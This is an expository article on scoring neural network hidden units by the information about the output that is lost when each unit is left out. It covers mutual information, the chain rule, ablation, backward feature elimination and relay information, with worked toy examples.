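# Ranking neural network units by the information lost when each is removed

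## Units, outputs and the information between them

Ranking the units of a neural network by information loss is a way to find which parts of the network carry the information it uses to produce its answers. A neural network turns an input, such as a picture of a handwritten digit, into an answer, such as the name of the digit, by passing numbers through successive layers of simple computing elements called units or neurons. Training sets the strengths of the connections between units, often millions of numbers, and nobody assigns the units their jobs. A person can therefore read every number in a trained network and still not know which units matter for its answers.

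The ranking gives each unit a score in bits. The score is the information that all the units in a layer together carry about the network's output, minus the information that remains when the calculation ignores that unit. The method uses information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to study the transmission of messages.

### Activations as random variables

A hidden unit belongs to a layer between the input and the output. It multiplies each number arriving from the layer below by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, write the result, the activation of unit j, in a form that simplifies to

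t_j = σ(b_j + Σ_p w_pj t_p)

where t_p is the activation of unit p in the layer below, w_pj the weight of the connection from p to j, b_j the constant (the bias) and σ the fixed function. A common choice for σ is the hyperbolic tangent, which keeps every activation between −1 and 1. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, one channel (all the values that one filter produces) takes the place of the single unit.

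The network's arithmetic is deterministic, so the same image always gives the same activations. But if the image is drawn at random from a dataset, then its true class (the label L), the activations Y_1 to Y_n of a hidden layer and the class that the network returns (the output O) are all random variables. The probability of each combination of their values is the number of inputs for which it occurs, divided by the total number of inputs in the dataset. Amjad and colleagues define the joint distribution of class and activation in this way, after sorting the continuous activations into a few discrete states so that repeated values can be counted.

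Each unit's score depends on the dataset as well as the network. A unit that responds only to closed loops in a digit would hardly vary on a dataset of 1s and 7s, so it would carry almost no information there, regardless of how it responds to 6s and 8s. Amjad and colleagues point out that a unit's activation may also vary with an input feature that changes a great deal but has no bearing on the class. The ranking therefore needs a measure of the information that a unit's activation shares with the output.

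### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain a random variable is before anyone observes it. For a variable X with probabilities p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

with logarithms to base 2, so that the result is in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a variable that always takes the same value has an entropy of 0. Cover and Thomas (2006), in *Elements of Information Theory*, work out the case of four outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, for which H = 7/4 bits. That is also the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the outcome, if the questioner asks about the likeliest one first, then about the second, and so on. With k equally likely outcomes the entropy is log k, which for ten digits comes to about 3.32 bits.

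The conditional entropy H(O|Y) is the uncertainty about the output that remains, on average, once the activation Y is known. To calculate it, one takes the inputs on which Y has a particular value, finds the entropy of O among them, does the same for every other value of Y, and averages the results, weighting each value by its frequency. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty:

I(O;Y) = H(O) − H(O|Y)

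Take a toy network with two hidden units, each either on or off, which behave like two independent fair coins as the input varies. Let the output be 1 if at least one of them is on, and 0 otherwise (the logical "or", an example that also appears in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures*, a set of lecture notes). Three of the four equally likely patterns give an output of 1, so

H(O) = 3/4 · log(4/3) + 1/4 · log 4 = 0.811 bit.

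When Y_1 is on, the output is 1, so no uncertainty remains. When Y_1 is off, the output depends only on the second coin, so one bit of uncertainty remains. The average is H(O|Y_1) = 0.5 bit, so I(O;Y_1) = 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bit.

In this example, finding Y_1 off raises the uncertainty about the output from 0.811 bit to 1 bit. A single observation can raise uncertainty, but the average over all values of Y_1 cannot, so mutual information is never negative. It is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. It is also symmetric: O carries as much information about Y_1 as Y_1 carries about O, so mutual information alone doesn't show which variable influences the other. It cannot exceed the entropy of either variable. A unit with two states therefore carries at most 1 bit about anything, and a layer needs at least four such units to tell ten digits apart.

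### Information that depends on the other units

A ranking by mutual information alone would treat each unit as if it were the only one in its layer. Conditional mutual information measures how much a unit adds when another is already known:

I(O;Y_2 | Y_1) = H(O|Y_1) − H(O|Y_1,Y_2)

In the toy network, knowing Y_1 leaves 0.5 bit of uncertainty about the output, and knowing both units leaves none. So the second unit adds 0.5 bit, more than the 0.311 bit it carries about the output on its own.

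The difference between I(O;Y_2) and I(O;Y_2 | Y_1) can be as large as 1 bit, the maximum for a binary output. If the output is instead 1 only when exactly one of the two units is on (the "exclusive or"), Y_2 alone gives no information about it. The output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether Y_2 is on or off, so I(O;Y_2) = 0. Once Y_1 is known, though, Y_2 determines the output, so I(O;Y_2 | Y_1) = 1 bit.

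Knowing one unit's value can also reduce the information another unit adds about the output to zero. Let Y_1 be a fair coin flip, and let Y_2 and the output both be exact copies of it. Y_2 alone provides one bit of information about the output, but it adds nothing once Y_1 is known.

| Rule for the output | Y_2 read alone | Y_2 when Y_1 is known | Both units together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if at least one unit is on | 0.311 bit | 0.5 bit | 0.811 bit |
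| 1 if exactly one unit is on | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Equal to Y_1, which Y_2 copies | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

Information theorists call it synergy when units carry information only in combination, as in the exclusive or, and redundancy when several units each carry the same information, as with the copied coin. Ranking units by the information each carries alone would put the two units of the exclusive or at the bottom, although together they determine the output.

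### The chain rule

In each row of the table the information in both units equals what one unit carries alone plus what the other adds to it. (The two units are interchangeable in all three examples, so the figure for Y_2 alone is also the figure for Y_1.) This is the chain rule for information:

I(O;Y_1,Y_2) = I(O;Y_1) + I(O;Y_2 | Y_1)

The proof takes three lines. Write the left-hand side as a difference of entropies, then subtract H(O|Y_1) and add it back:

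I(O;Y_1,Y_2) = H(O) − H(O|Y_1,Y_2)

= [H(O) − H(O|Y_1)] + [H(O|Y_1) − H(O|Y_1,Y_2)]

= I(O;Y_1) + I(O;Y_2 | Y_1)

The same trick works for any number of units. Inserting H(O|Y_1), then H(O|Y_1,Y_2), and so on up the list gives

I(O;Y_1,…,Y_n) = I(O;Y_1) + I(O;Y_2 | Y_1) + … + I(O;Y_n | Y_1,…,Y_{n−1})

Each term is how much uncertainty about the output falls when one more unit's activation is added to those already known. No term can be negative, so a set of units carries at least as much information about the output as any of its subsets. If the network computes its output from this layer alone, the exact activations of all n units determine the output, and the terms add up to H(O).

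The individual terms depend on the order of the units. With the copied coin, whichever unit comes first receives 1 bit and the other receives 0. The sum stays the same because the left-hand side depends only on the whole set. A layer of 20 units has about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, many of which give the same unit different shares. Any method that uses the chain rule to score units must therefore specify what each unit is conditioned on.

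### From label to output

*Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks* (Hintze and Adami, 2023) treats a network as a channel in Shannon's sense, with the label at one end and the output at the other. Before training, the weights are random, so the outputs have little to do with the labels and the mutual information between them, I(L;O), is low. If training succeeds perfectly, the output always matches the label and I(L;O) reaches the entropy of the labels, about 3.32 bits for ten equally frequent digits. All of this information has to pass through the hidden layer, so the hidden layer's entropy must be at least as large.

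The steps form a chain: label, input, hidden layer, output. Someone means to write a 7 and produces an image, the network computes the hidden activations from the image, and it computes the output from the hidden activations. Each variable depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. For such a chain the data processing inequality holds. With X for the input and Y for the whole hidden layer,

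I(L;O) ≤ I(L;Y) ≤ I(L;X)

No step of computation can add information about the label that the previous step has lost. Cover and Thomas prove the inequality with the chain rule, by splitting the information that Y and O jointly carry about L in both possible orders:

I(L;O) + I(L;Y | O) = I(L;Y) + I(L;O | Y)

The last term is zero because, once the hidden activations are known, the label makes no further difference to the output. The second term on the left cannot be negative, so I(L;O) ≤ I(L;Y). The same argument one step earlier gives the other half. Both steps together require O to depend on X only through Y. In practice, this condition fails if some connections skip the hidden layer and run straight from the input to the output, and the output may then carry information about the label that the hidden layer lacks.

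The data processing inequality limits the information in whole layers but does not limit single units in the same way. Amjad and colleagues trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 100 units each on handwritten digits, and found that individual units tended to carry more information about the class in the second hidden layer than in the first. Since the second layer as a whole cannot carry more than the first, they interpreted this as a sign of greater redundancy, with more units in the deeper layer carrying the same information. Comparing the scores of single units across layers is therefore risky, and a ranking is easier to interpret within one layer.

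### Leaving a unit out and switching it off

To compute an information score for a unit, an analyst runs the network over the dataset, records the output and every unit's activation for each input, and then calculates how much information the other units' activations carry about the output. This leaves the network and its outputs unchanged. Switching a unit off, called knockout or ablation, alters the network itself. The analyst fixes the unit's activation, usually at zero, which changes the sum that every downstream unit receives, then runs the inputs again and checks whether the outputs change.

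Leaving a unit out of the information calculation can give a completely different result from switching it off in the network. Suppose the network computes its output from Y_1, while Y_2 merely copies Y_1 and isn't connected to the output. Leaving Y_1 out loses no information, because the calculation still includes Y_2, but switching Y_1 off stops the output from following the input. Hintze and Adami think such inert copies are unlikely in the small networks they study, but more common in networks with several layers or with connections that feed activations back. The results can also differ for a unit whose activation is 1.0 for every input. It has no entropy and so carries no information, but the next layer includes its contribution in every sum, so forcing it to zero may well change the answers.

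Leaving a unit out shows how well an observer could predict the output from the remaining activations. The observer cannot tell from the recorded activations whether the network uses the unit, because that is a causal question.

### Origin of the method

Hintze and Adami developed their version of the ranking while looking for functional modules, groups of units that together perform one task. In the brain, functional magnetic resonance imaging can locate such groups because active tissue consumes more oxygen and neurons with a common task often lie close together. Neither clue is available in an artificial network, because a unit does the same arithmetic whether or not its result matters, and the units in a layer can swap places freely as long as their weights move with them. Hintze and Adami instead looked for modules in the flow of information. Their measure, which they called relay information,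 is the information that passes from label to output through a chosen set of units.

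## Scoring one unit by the information lost without it

Under the chain rule, a unit's share of the layer's information depends on its place in the order. The leave-one-out score settles this by putting the unit in question last. Write Y_−i for all the units of the layer except unit i, and treat them as a single block:

I(O;Y_1,…,Y_n) = I(O;Y_−i) + I(O;Y_i | Y_−i)

Moving one term across gives the score of unit i:

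I(O;Y_i | Y_−i) = I(O;Y_1,…,Y_n) − I(O;Y_−i)

The right-hand side is the information about the output that an observer loses by recording every unit except i. The method places each unit last when scoring it, so the analyst doesn't have to choose an order. Scoring a layer of 20 units takes 21 calculations, one for the whole layer and one with each unit removed.

In terms of entropy, the score is H(O|Y_−i) − H(O|Y_1,…,Y_n). If the activations are exact and the network computes its output from this layer alone, the second entropy is zero, so the score is H(O|Y_−i). Binning the activations usually makes the second entropy positive, because two inputs can fall into the same bins and still produce different outputs.

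You can calculate unit i's score by hand by first grouping the inputs so that every other unit has the same state for all inputs in a group. You then find the mutual information between unit i and the output within each group and average the results, weighting each group by its share of the inputs. A group adds bits to the score only if the output varies within it, and only to the extent that unit i's activation varies with the output.

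### Properties of the score

The score is never negative. To see why, take one group of inputs, and let p(o,y) be the proportion of the group with output o and unit state y. The mutual information inside the group is

Σ p(o,y) log [p(o,y) / (p(o)p(y))]

where the sum covers the pairs that occur. For any positive number t, ln t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Putting t = p(o)p(y)/p(o,y) gives

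−Σ p(o,y) ln t ≥ Σ p(o,y)(1 − t) = 1 − Σ p(o)p(y) ≥ 0

and dividing by ln 2 converts the result to bits. The score is an average of such group values, so it cannot be negative either.

The same proof shows that the score is zero exactly when t = 1 throughout every group, which means that the output and unit i are independent once the other units are fixed. If the exact activations determine the output, this independence holds exactly when the other units alone determine the output. An observer can therefore do without a unit that scores zero, as long as all the others remain.

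The unit's own entropy sets an upper limit. Because mutual information is symmetric,

I(O;Y_i | Y_−i) = H(Y_i | Y_−i) − H(Y_i | O,Y_−i) ≤ H(Y_i | Y_−i) ≤ H(Y_i)

The middle expression, H(Y_i | Y_−i), is often a much tighter limit than the entropy. It measures the part of the unit's activity that the other units don't predict, so a unit that the others fully predict scores 0 even if it follows the output closely.

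With exact activations, a positive score also proves that the network uses the unit. If the calculation above the layer ignored unit i, the other units would determine the output, so H(O|Y_−i) and the score would both be zero. A unit that the network uses can still score zero if another unit in the layer duplicates it. With binned activations, an unused unit can score above zero, because it may carry detail about the input that binning removed from the used units.

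A unit's score depends on the other units in the layer, so it can change even when the unit itself does not. Adding an exact copy of the unit to the layer can lower its score from 1 bit to 0. If the target is the exclusive or of two units and only one is in the layer, adding the other can raise the first unit's score from 0 to 1 bit.

For the same reason the scores need not add up to the information in the layer. They sum to 2 bits for the exclusive or and to 0 for the copied coin, although each pair carries 1 bit. For any two units the sum exceeds the pair's information by

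I(O;Y_1,Y_2) − I(O;Y_1) − I(O;Y_2)

which is positive when the units complement each other and negative when they mostly repeat each other. In the "or" network it is 0.811 − 0.311 − 0.311 = 0.189 bit, so the scores of 0.5 bit each add up to 1 bit. Dividing a unit's score by the layer's total therefore doesn't give a percentage contribution.

### A layer of five units

A small layer can contain a duplicated pair, a complementary pair and a useless unit at once. Let A, B and N be independent fair bits, and let the output be the pair (A,B), which has four equally likely values and so an entropy of 2 bits. Units Y_1 and Y_2 both copy A. Y_3 is N, and Y_4 is B xor N, which is 1 when B and N differ. Y_5 is a fair bit independent of the rest. The layer determines the output completely, since either Y_1 or Y_2 gives A, and Y_3 xor Y_4 gives B.

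| Unit | Value | Single-unit information | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y_1 | A | 1 bit | 0 |
| Y_2 | A | 1 bit | 0 |
| Y_3 | N | 0 | 1 bit |
| Y_4 | B xor N | 0 | 1 bit |
| Y_5 | unrelated | 0 | 0 |

Y_1 alone narrows the output from four possible values to two, which gives 1 bit of information, and so does Y_2. Y_3 is a coin flip independent of A and B. Y_4 is computed using B, but because N is fair, Y_4 is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether B is 0 or 1, so Y_4 alone gives no information about the output.

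Leaving out only one of Y_1 and Y_2 loses no information, because the other still gives A. Without Y_3, the observer still knows A but can't find B from Y_4 without N, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains. We can check the score of Y_4 by the grouping method. Among the inputs with Y_1 = Y_2 = 1, Y_3 = 0 and Y_5 = 0, half have the output (1,0) and Y_4 = 0, and the other half have the output (1,1) and Y_4 = 1. Knowing Y_4 therefore removes 1 bit of uncertainty about the output in this group, and the same is true in the seven other groups. Leaving out Y_5 loses no information.

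Suppose an analyst can keep only two units. Ranking by single-unit information selects Y_1 and Y_2, which both give A, so B is lost. Ranking by leave-one-out score selects Y_3 and Y_4, which give B but not A. Either choice preserves 1 of the 2 bits. Keeping both bits requires three units: Y_3, Y_4 and either Y_1 or Y_2. Y_1, Y_2 and Y_5 all have a leave-one-out score of 0, so an analyst who deleted every unit with that score at once would lose A entirely.

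Both columns happen to add up to 2 bits, the total information in the layer. But the single-unit column includes A twice and omits B, while the leave-one-out column includes B twice and omits A. A sum that matches the total is therefore not evidence that the shares are right.

In this layer, only the unrelated unit has a zero in both columns, but in other layers, deleting every unit with two zeros could lose information. If this layer also contained a copy of Y_3 and a copy of Y_4, all four of these units would have zeros in both columns, even though they are the only source of B. A unit can also score zero without having an exact copy. Hintze and Adami point out that one group of units may duplicate what another group carries, and then removing any single member of either group loses no information.

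### The loss of a refitted predictor

The score has a second reading that involves no explicit information theory. Suppose an analyst trains a separate predictor to guess the network's output from the recorded activations. For each pattern of activations y, the predictor gives every possible output o a probability q(o|y). Its log-loss on an input is −log q(o|y) for the output that actually occurred: 0 if the predictor was certain and right, 1 bit if it gave that output a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4. The average over the dataset splits into two parts:

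average log-loss = H(O|Y) + average of Σ_o p(o|y) log [p(o|y) / q(o|y)]

Here Y stands for the units the predictor can read, and p(o|y) is the true frequency of each output among inputs that produce the pattern y. The last term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predictor's probabilities match the true frequencies and positive otherwise. The lowest possible loss is therefore H(O|Y).

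Now the analyst takes unit i away and fits the best predictor again. The loss becomes H(O|Y_−i), so it has risen by

H(O|Y_−i) − H(O|Y_1,…,Y_n) = I(O;Y_i | Y_−i)

which is the leave-one-out score. In the five-unit layer, a predictor that has lost Y_4 can do no better than give probability 1/2 to each of two outputs, so its loss rises from 0 to 1 bit. A predictor that has lost Y_1 simply learns to read A from Y_2 and loses nothing.

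*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) proves this result for features, the input variables of a predictive model, such as a patient's age. Covert and colleagues define the predictive power of a set of features as the reduction in loss compared with the best constant guess. Under log-loss and with an optimal classifier, this equals the mutual information between the set and the true class, and adding feature i to a set S raises it by the conditional mutual information between the feature and the class, given S. *Large Language Model Pruning* (Huang, Song and Pao, 2024) applies the idea of features to hidden activations, treating the values of neurons as features and the pruning of neurons as feature selection. The leave-one-out score is the case in which S contains all the other features and the network's output replaces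 the class.

Machine-learning researchers already use this procedure, which they call a feature ablation study. They train one model on all the features, then another model for each feature, leaving that feature out, and record how much the loss rises. They can also train a model on each feature alone, which corresponds to single-unit information. Covert and colleagues find the same weaknesses that the five-unit layer shows. An ablation study makes two perfectly correlated features look unimportant, and single-feature models understate features that complement each other. To address this, they average a feature's contribution over all subsets of the other features.

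The sum of the leave-one-out scores of the units in a set, plus a suitable constant, gives an estimate of the information that set carries about the output. The estimate is exact for the whole layer and for the layer minus any one unit, but it can be wrong when two or more units are missing. In the five-unit layer, the constant is 0. With Y_1 and Y_2 missing, the remaining scores add up to 2 bits, but the remaining units carry only 1 bit about the output. With Y_3 and Y_4 missing, the remaining scores add up to 0, but the remaining units again carry 1 bit.

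Real predictors fall short of the best possible one, and this affects the measured score. If the predictor with all the units has an excess loss of e_all, and the predictor without unit i has an excess loss of e_−i, then the analyst measures

score + e_−i − e_all

Poor training of the predictor for the reduced layer makes the unit look more important than it is, while poor training of the predictor for the full layer makes it look less important and can make the estimated score negative, which the true score never is. Training both predictors the same way and testing them on inputs held out from training reduces these errors but does not eliminate them.

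In principle, the analyst can skip the training, because the part of the network above the layer already turns activations into outputs. For each input, the analyst holds the other units at their recorded values and averages the network's output over the values that unit i takes on inputs where the others have those same values. This average is the true distribution of the output given the other units, which is the distribution the best predictor would give. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that the same averaging yields the mutual information between a set of features and a model's own output, even if the model is inaccurate. Replacing the model's output with the true class requires assuming that the model is optimal. In practice, it is hard to find enough inputs on which the other units agree, and the paper warns that filtering the data this way works badly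 with many variables or continuous values.

A common shortcut is to draw the replacement values for unit i from the whole dataset, regardless of the other units, but the resulting score no longer measures the information lost. Suppose the network in the five-unit example reads A from Y_1 and does not use Y_2. Random replacement values for Y_1 sometimes differ from Y_2, which never happens on real inputs, and the network gets A wrong half the time. Averaging its outputs over these replacements gives a rise in loss of 1 bit for Y_1 and 0 for Y_2, although both have a leave-one-out score of 0. The shortcut shows which of the two copies the network reads, and may be the better tool for that purpose. Covert and colleagues likewise recommend methods based on intervention to users who care mainly about how the model calculates its predictions.

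### Backward elimination in feature selection

Judging a variable by what the others cannot replace began in feature selection, the problem of choosing which measurements to give a classifier, and was later applied to hidden units. A gene expression dataset may have more than 10,000 features, many of them irrelevant to the task or repeated by others. In *Toward Optimal Feature Selection*, Koller and Sahami (1996) argued for eliminating a feature if it adds little or no information to the remaining features. This rule covers both an irrelevant feature, like Y_5 in the example, and a redundant one, like Y_1 while Y_2 is present. They also gave an efficient algorithm that approximates the ideal criterion and examined when it succeeds.

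The criterion is the average of log [p(o|all features) / p(o|kept features)], where O replaces the class being predicted. It measures how far the best prediction shifts when the classifier has only the kept features. *Conditional Likelihood Maximisation* (Brown, Pocock and colleagues, 2012) shows that this average equals I(O; removed features | kept features). When only one unit is removed, this quantity is the leave-one-out score.

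Brown and colleagues regard the criterion as a sensible but ad hoc choice on Koller and Sahami's part, and derive it from a standard statistical principle. A classifier that fits the data well gives high probability to the classes that actually occurred, and the conditional likelihood is the product of those probabilities. With enough data, the negative average logarithm of the likelihood approaches

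E log [p(o|kept) / q(o|kept)] + I(O;removed | kept) + H(O|all)

where E stands for the average over the data. The classifier's own errors, given the features it has, determine the first of these terms. The last term is the uncertainty that no choice of features can remove. Only the middle term measures the cost of leaving features out, so whoever picks the features before building the classifier should make it as small as possible.

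From this they prove that backward elimination, which starts with all the features and removes them one at a time, causes the smallest possible drop in likelihood at each step if it removes the feature with the lowest I(O;Y_k | the other kept features). By the chain rule, moving feature k from the kept set to the removed set raises the middle term by exactly this amount. For a full layer, the feature to remove is the unit at the bottom of the leave-one-out ranking.

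The theorem covers one removal at a time. In the five-unit layer, Y_1, Y_2 and Y_5 each score 0, so removing any one of them loses no information. But once Y_1 is gone, the score of Y_2 rises to 1 bit, so the analyst has to recompute the scores before removing anything else. Even then, the best single steps need not lead to the best final set, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge. Nilsson, Peña and colleagues (2007) proved that a simple form of backward elimination does find an optimal set, given unlimited data, when the data distribution is strictly positive, which roughly means that no combination of feature values is impossible. They argue that measurement noise makes most practical data meet this condition. The argument applies poorly to hidden units, because a network computes its activations without measurement noise and exact copies make some combinations impossible.

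Brown and colleagues also split the score into three parts, which accounts for every entry in the five-unit table. Applying the chain rule in both orders to the information that unit i shares with the output and the other units gives

I(O;Y_i | Y_−i) = I(O;Y_i) − I(Y_i;Y_−i) + I(Y_i;Y_−i | O)

The right-hand side starts from the single-unit information, subtracts what the unit shares with the other units, and adds what it shares with them among inputs that have the same output. For Y_1 the sum is 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, because Y_2 repeats it. For Y_3 it is 0 − 0 + 1 = 1, because Y_3 and Y_4 are independent over the whole dataset but always equal among inputs with B = 0 and always different among inputs with B = 1. For Y_5 all three terms are 0. Correlated units are therefore not necessarily redundant. Two of them can give more information about the output together than the sum of what each gives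 alone, if their correlation is stronger among inputs with the same output than overall.

The exact zeros in the example rarely appear in practice. Brown and colleagues note that estimation errors almost always leave a small remainder, so working algorithms allow removal when a score is close to zero. They also note that estimates become less reliable as the number of conditioning variables increases. The leave-one-out score conditions on every other unit in the layer. With 20 two-state units, the other 19 can form 2^19 patterns, more than half a million, many of which may occur once or never in a dataset of ordinary size.

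## Choosing what the units should carry information about: label, output or both

The leave-one-out score measures information about the output. Replacing the output with the label gives I(L;Y_i | Y_−i), the information about the true class that an observer loses without unit i. Hintze and Adami's relay information counts only the information that the units share with both the label and the output. If a network makes no errors, its output always equals the label, so the choice of target makes no difference.

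### Three targets

Suppose a network sorts pictures into four classes by the shape and colour of an object. The label is a pair of independent fair bits (A,B), where A is 1 for a round object and B is 1 for a red one. In the training pictures, the red objects happened to have bright backgrounds, and the network learned to predict colour from the background. In the pictures used for the analysis, the background brightness N is a fair bit independent of A and B. The network therefore outputs (A,N), which always gives the right shape but gives the right colour only half the time.

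Suppose the hidden layer has three units, with Y_1 = A, Y_2 = B and Y_3 = N. All outgoing weights from Y_2 are zero, so the network detects the colour but does not use it.

| Unit | Value | Leave-one-out score for the label | Leave-one-out score for the output | Shared by unit, label and output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y_1 | A | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Y_2 | B | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Y_3 | N | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |

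An engineer who wants to repair this network needs the scores for the label. Retraining the output weights to use Y_2 instead of Y_3 would correct every mistake, but pruning the layer by its output scores would already have deleted Y_2. Someone who wants to explain the network's answers, including the wrong ones, needs the scores for the output, because Y_3 causes all the errors but scores 0 for the label. The last column shows which units carry information about the true class through to the answer, and only Y_1 scores above zero there.

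A unit can score well for both label and output even if none of its information about the label reaches the output. For example, Y_2 and Y_3 could be merged into a single unit with four activation levels, close to −1 when N = 0 and close to 1 when N = 1, with a small shift up or down depending on B. If the next layer responds only to the large difference, the merged unit scores 1 bit for the label (from B) and 1 bit for the output (from N), but its information about B is lost. Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant*, describe the same possibility in brain recordings: a neuron's activity can carry information about both a stimulus and an animal's choice, even though the animal doesn't use the neuron's information about the stimulus.

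The scores for label and output cannot differ by much in an accurate network. By the chain rule,

I(O;Y_i | Y_−i) ≤ I(L,O;Y_i | Y_−i) = I(L;Y_i | Y_−i) + I(O;Y_i | L,Y_−i)

and the last term is at most H(O|L). Swapping L and O gives the same limit in the other direction, with H(L|O). For ten digits and an accuracy of 96%, a standard bound called Fano's inequality puts both entropies at no more than 0.37 bit. A unit with an output score of 0.9 bit must then have a label score of at least 0.53 bit, but a unit with an output score of 0.2 bit may have a label score of 0. The choice of target mostly affects the lower part of the ranking.

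Some researchers have used such quantities as training goals. *What should a neuron aim for?* (2024) gave every hidden neuron its own objective, based on the information it shares with its input, the other neurons in its layer and the label. On handwritten digits, the best objectives strongly rewarded information about the label that the other neurons lacked, and slightly rewarded relevant information that several neurons shared. They penalised information that was irrelevant to the task and already present elsewhere in the layer. One version matched ordinary training for layers of up to 100 neurons. Feedback from the next layer could replace the label during training and still give solid performance, especially in large layers, though a finished network's errors may still matter to an analyst.

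An analyst can also select units without any outside target. *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* (2026) shows how to find the subset of neurons that best preserves the information in the hidden layer itself, by minimising a quantity called mapping entropy. This method is useful for getting a smaller description of the layer. It cannot separate the three units in the table, because A, B and N are all independent fair bits that differ only in their relation to the label and the output.

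### Information common to three variables

Hintze and Adami build relay information from a quantity for three variables:

I(L;O;Y) = H(L) + H(O) + H(Y) − H(L,O) − H(L,Y) − H(O,Y) + H(L,O,Y)

Grouping the terms makes it easier to read. H(L) + H(O) − H(L,O) is the mutual information I(L;O), and the other four terms add up to −I(L;O|Y). So

I(L;O;Y) = I(L;O) − I(L;O|Y)

The three-way information is the part of the association between label and output that disappears once Y is known. In the table, label and output share 1 bit, the shape. Among pictures with the same value of Y_1, the label varies only in B and the output only in N, so they share no information, and the three-way information for Y_1 is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Label and output still share 1 bit when Y_2 is known, so the three-way information for Y_2 is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. It is also 0 for the merged unit.

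Unlike the mutual information of two variables, this quantity can be negative. Suppose the label L and a nuisance feature N are independent fair bits, and the network returns O = L xor N. The output equals the label when N = 0 and is its opposite when N = 1. Over the whole dataset the output is right half the time and I(L;O) = 0, but for either value of N the output determines the label, so I(L;O|N) = 1 bit. The three-way information is therefore 0 − 1 = −1 bit. A positive value means that a unit accounts for an association between label and output, and a negative value means that knowing the unit reveals a hidden association. Hintze and Adami draw the quantity as an area where the ellipses of an entropy diagram overlap, which is useful as long as the value is positive.

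For the layer as a whole, I(L;O|Y) is 0, as in the proof of the data processing inequality, so

I(L;O;Y) = I(L;O)

### Kept units and removed units

To find out which units relay this information, Hintze and Adami divide the layer into a kept set Y_R and a removed set Y_0. Ideally, the removed units relay none of it, for instance because their connections to the input or the output have zero weight, and I(L;O;Y_0) = 0. The obvious measure of what the kept units relay would then be I(L;O;Y_R).

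Hintze and Adami decided against this measure because of idle copies of relay units. A search for the relays may well put such a copy in the removed set, which then shares information with label and output after all. To eliminate that contribution, they condition on the removed units:

I_R = I(L;O;Y_R | Y_0)

Conditioning each term of the earlier formula on Y_0 gives

I_R = I(L;O|Y_0) − I(L;O|Y_R,Y_0)

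Together Y_R and Y_0 make up the whole layer, so the last term is I(L;O|Y), which is 0 when the activations are exact. What remains is

I_R = I(L;O|Y_0)

Relay information is the association between label and output that the removed units don't explain. By definition, all of it counts as relayed by the kept units, although they no longer appear in the formula.

After binning, the coarse states of the layer may no longer determine the output, so I(L;O|Y) can be positive. It has the same value for every division of the layer, however, because the kept and removed sets always add up to the same units. Binning therefore subtracts one constant from every value of I_R, and the constant cancels when an analyst calculates the loss from one removal to the next. (Binning also changes I(L;O|Y_0) itself, and that change does not cancel.)

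Sardar, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of Sparsely Distributed Representations to Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, describe I_R as the information that passes through a subset of the hidden units and not through the rest of the layer. The formula fits this description when units are duplicated. Suppose Y_1 relays one bit from label to output and Y_2 is an idle copy of it. With Y_2 in the removed set, I(L;O|Y_2) = 0, so the relay information of Y_1 is 0 because none of the bit is exclusive to it. The unconditional measure I(L;O;Y_1) would give 1 bit. Hintze and Adami introduced the conditioning to exclude idle copies, but in this case it gives Y_1 a score of 0 even though Y_1 relays the bit.

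### One class at a time

The same construction works for a single class. Hintze and Adami split the label into one variable per numeral, Z_1 to Z_10, and the output likewise, and define the relay information about numeral i as

I_R(i) = I(Z_i;O_i;Y_R | Y_0)

If Z_7 is 1 for pictures of a 7 and 0 for all others, and O_7 is 1 when the network answers "7", then I_R(7) covers only telling 7s from other digits. With ten equally frequent digits, Z_7 has an entropy of 0.469 bit, so the whole layer can relay at most 0.469 bit about whether a picture shows a 7.

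The ten class-specific values don't add up to the relay information about the full label, because the ten questions overlap. A picture known to be a 7, for example, is also known not to be a 3. In a perfect network, each value for the whole layer would be 0.469 bit, for a total of 4.69 bits, but the label's entropy is only 3.32 bits. Class-specific values are useful for comparing units within one class. Sardar and colleagues arrange them in a matrix of classes by units to see which units take part in which tasks.

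### Two ways to count a loss

I_R depends only on the removed units, whereas the leave-one-out score depends on what an observer can learn from the kept units. The difference is easiest to see when the network is always right, so that L = O. Relay information is then

I_R = I(O;O|Y_0) = H(O|Y_0)

and the information in the kept set is

I(O;Y_R) = H(O) − H(O|Y_R)

Both start at H(O) when the layer is complete and end at 0 when every unit has been removed. In between, they can behave in opposite ways. Two examples, in which the output is a fair bit, are a pair of units that each copy the output and a pair whose exclusive-or is the output.

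| Units | Measure | Both kept | One removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | I(O;Y_R) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Two copies | I_R | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or pair | I(O;Y_R) | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or pair | I_R | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

The rows for I(O;Y_R) follow from the earlier examples of copies and the exclusive-or. I_R behaves differently because it depends on the removed unit. A removed copy determines the output and leaves no uncertainty about it, so I_R falls from 1 bit to 0 at the first removal. A removed member of the exclusive-or pair gives no information about the output by itself, so I_R stays at 1 bit until the second removal.

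The chain rule gives the reason. Moving unit i from the kept set to the removed set costs

I(O;Y_i | the other kept units)

when the analyst counts I(O;Y_R), and

I(O;Y_i | the units already removed)

when the analyst counts I_R. Each series of losses adds up to the information in the whole layer, because each is the chain rule applied to the same order of units, once from the back and once from the front. At the first removal all the other units are still in the kept set, so the loss in I(O;Y_R) is the leave-one-out score. The removed set is still empty, so the loss in I_R is I(O;Y_i), the single-unit information.

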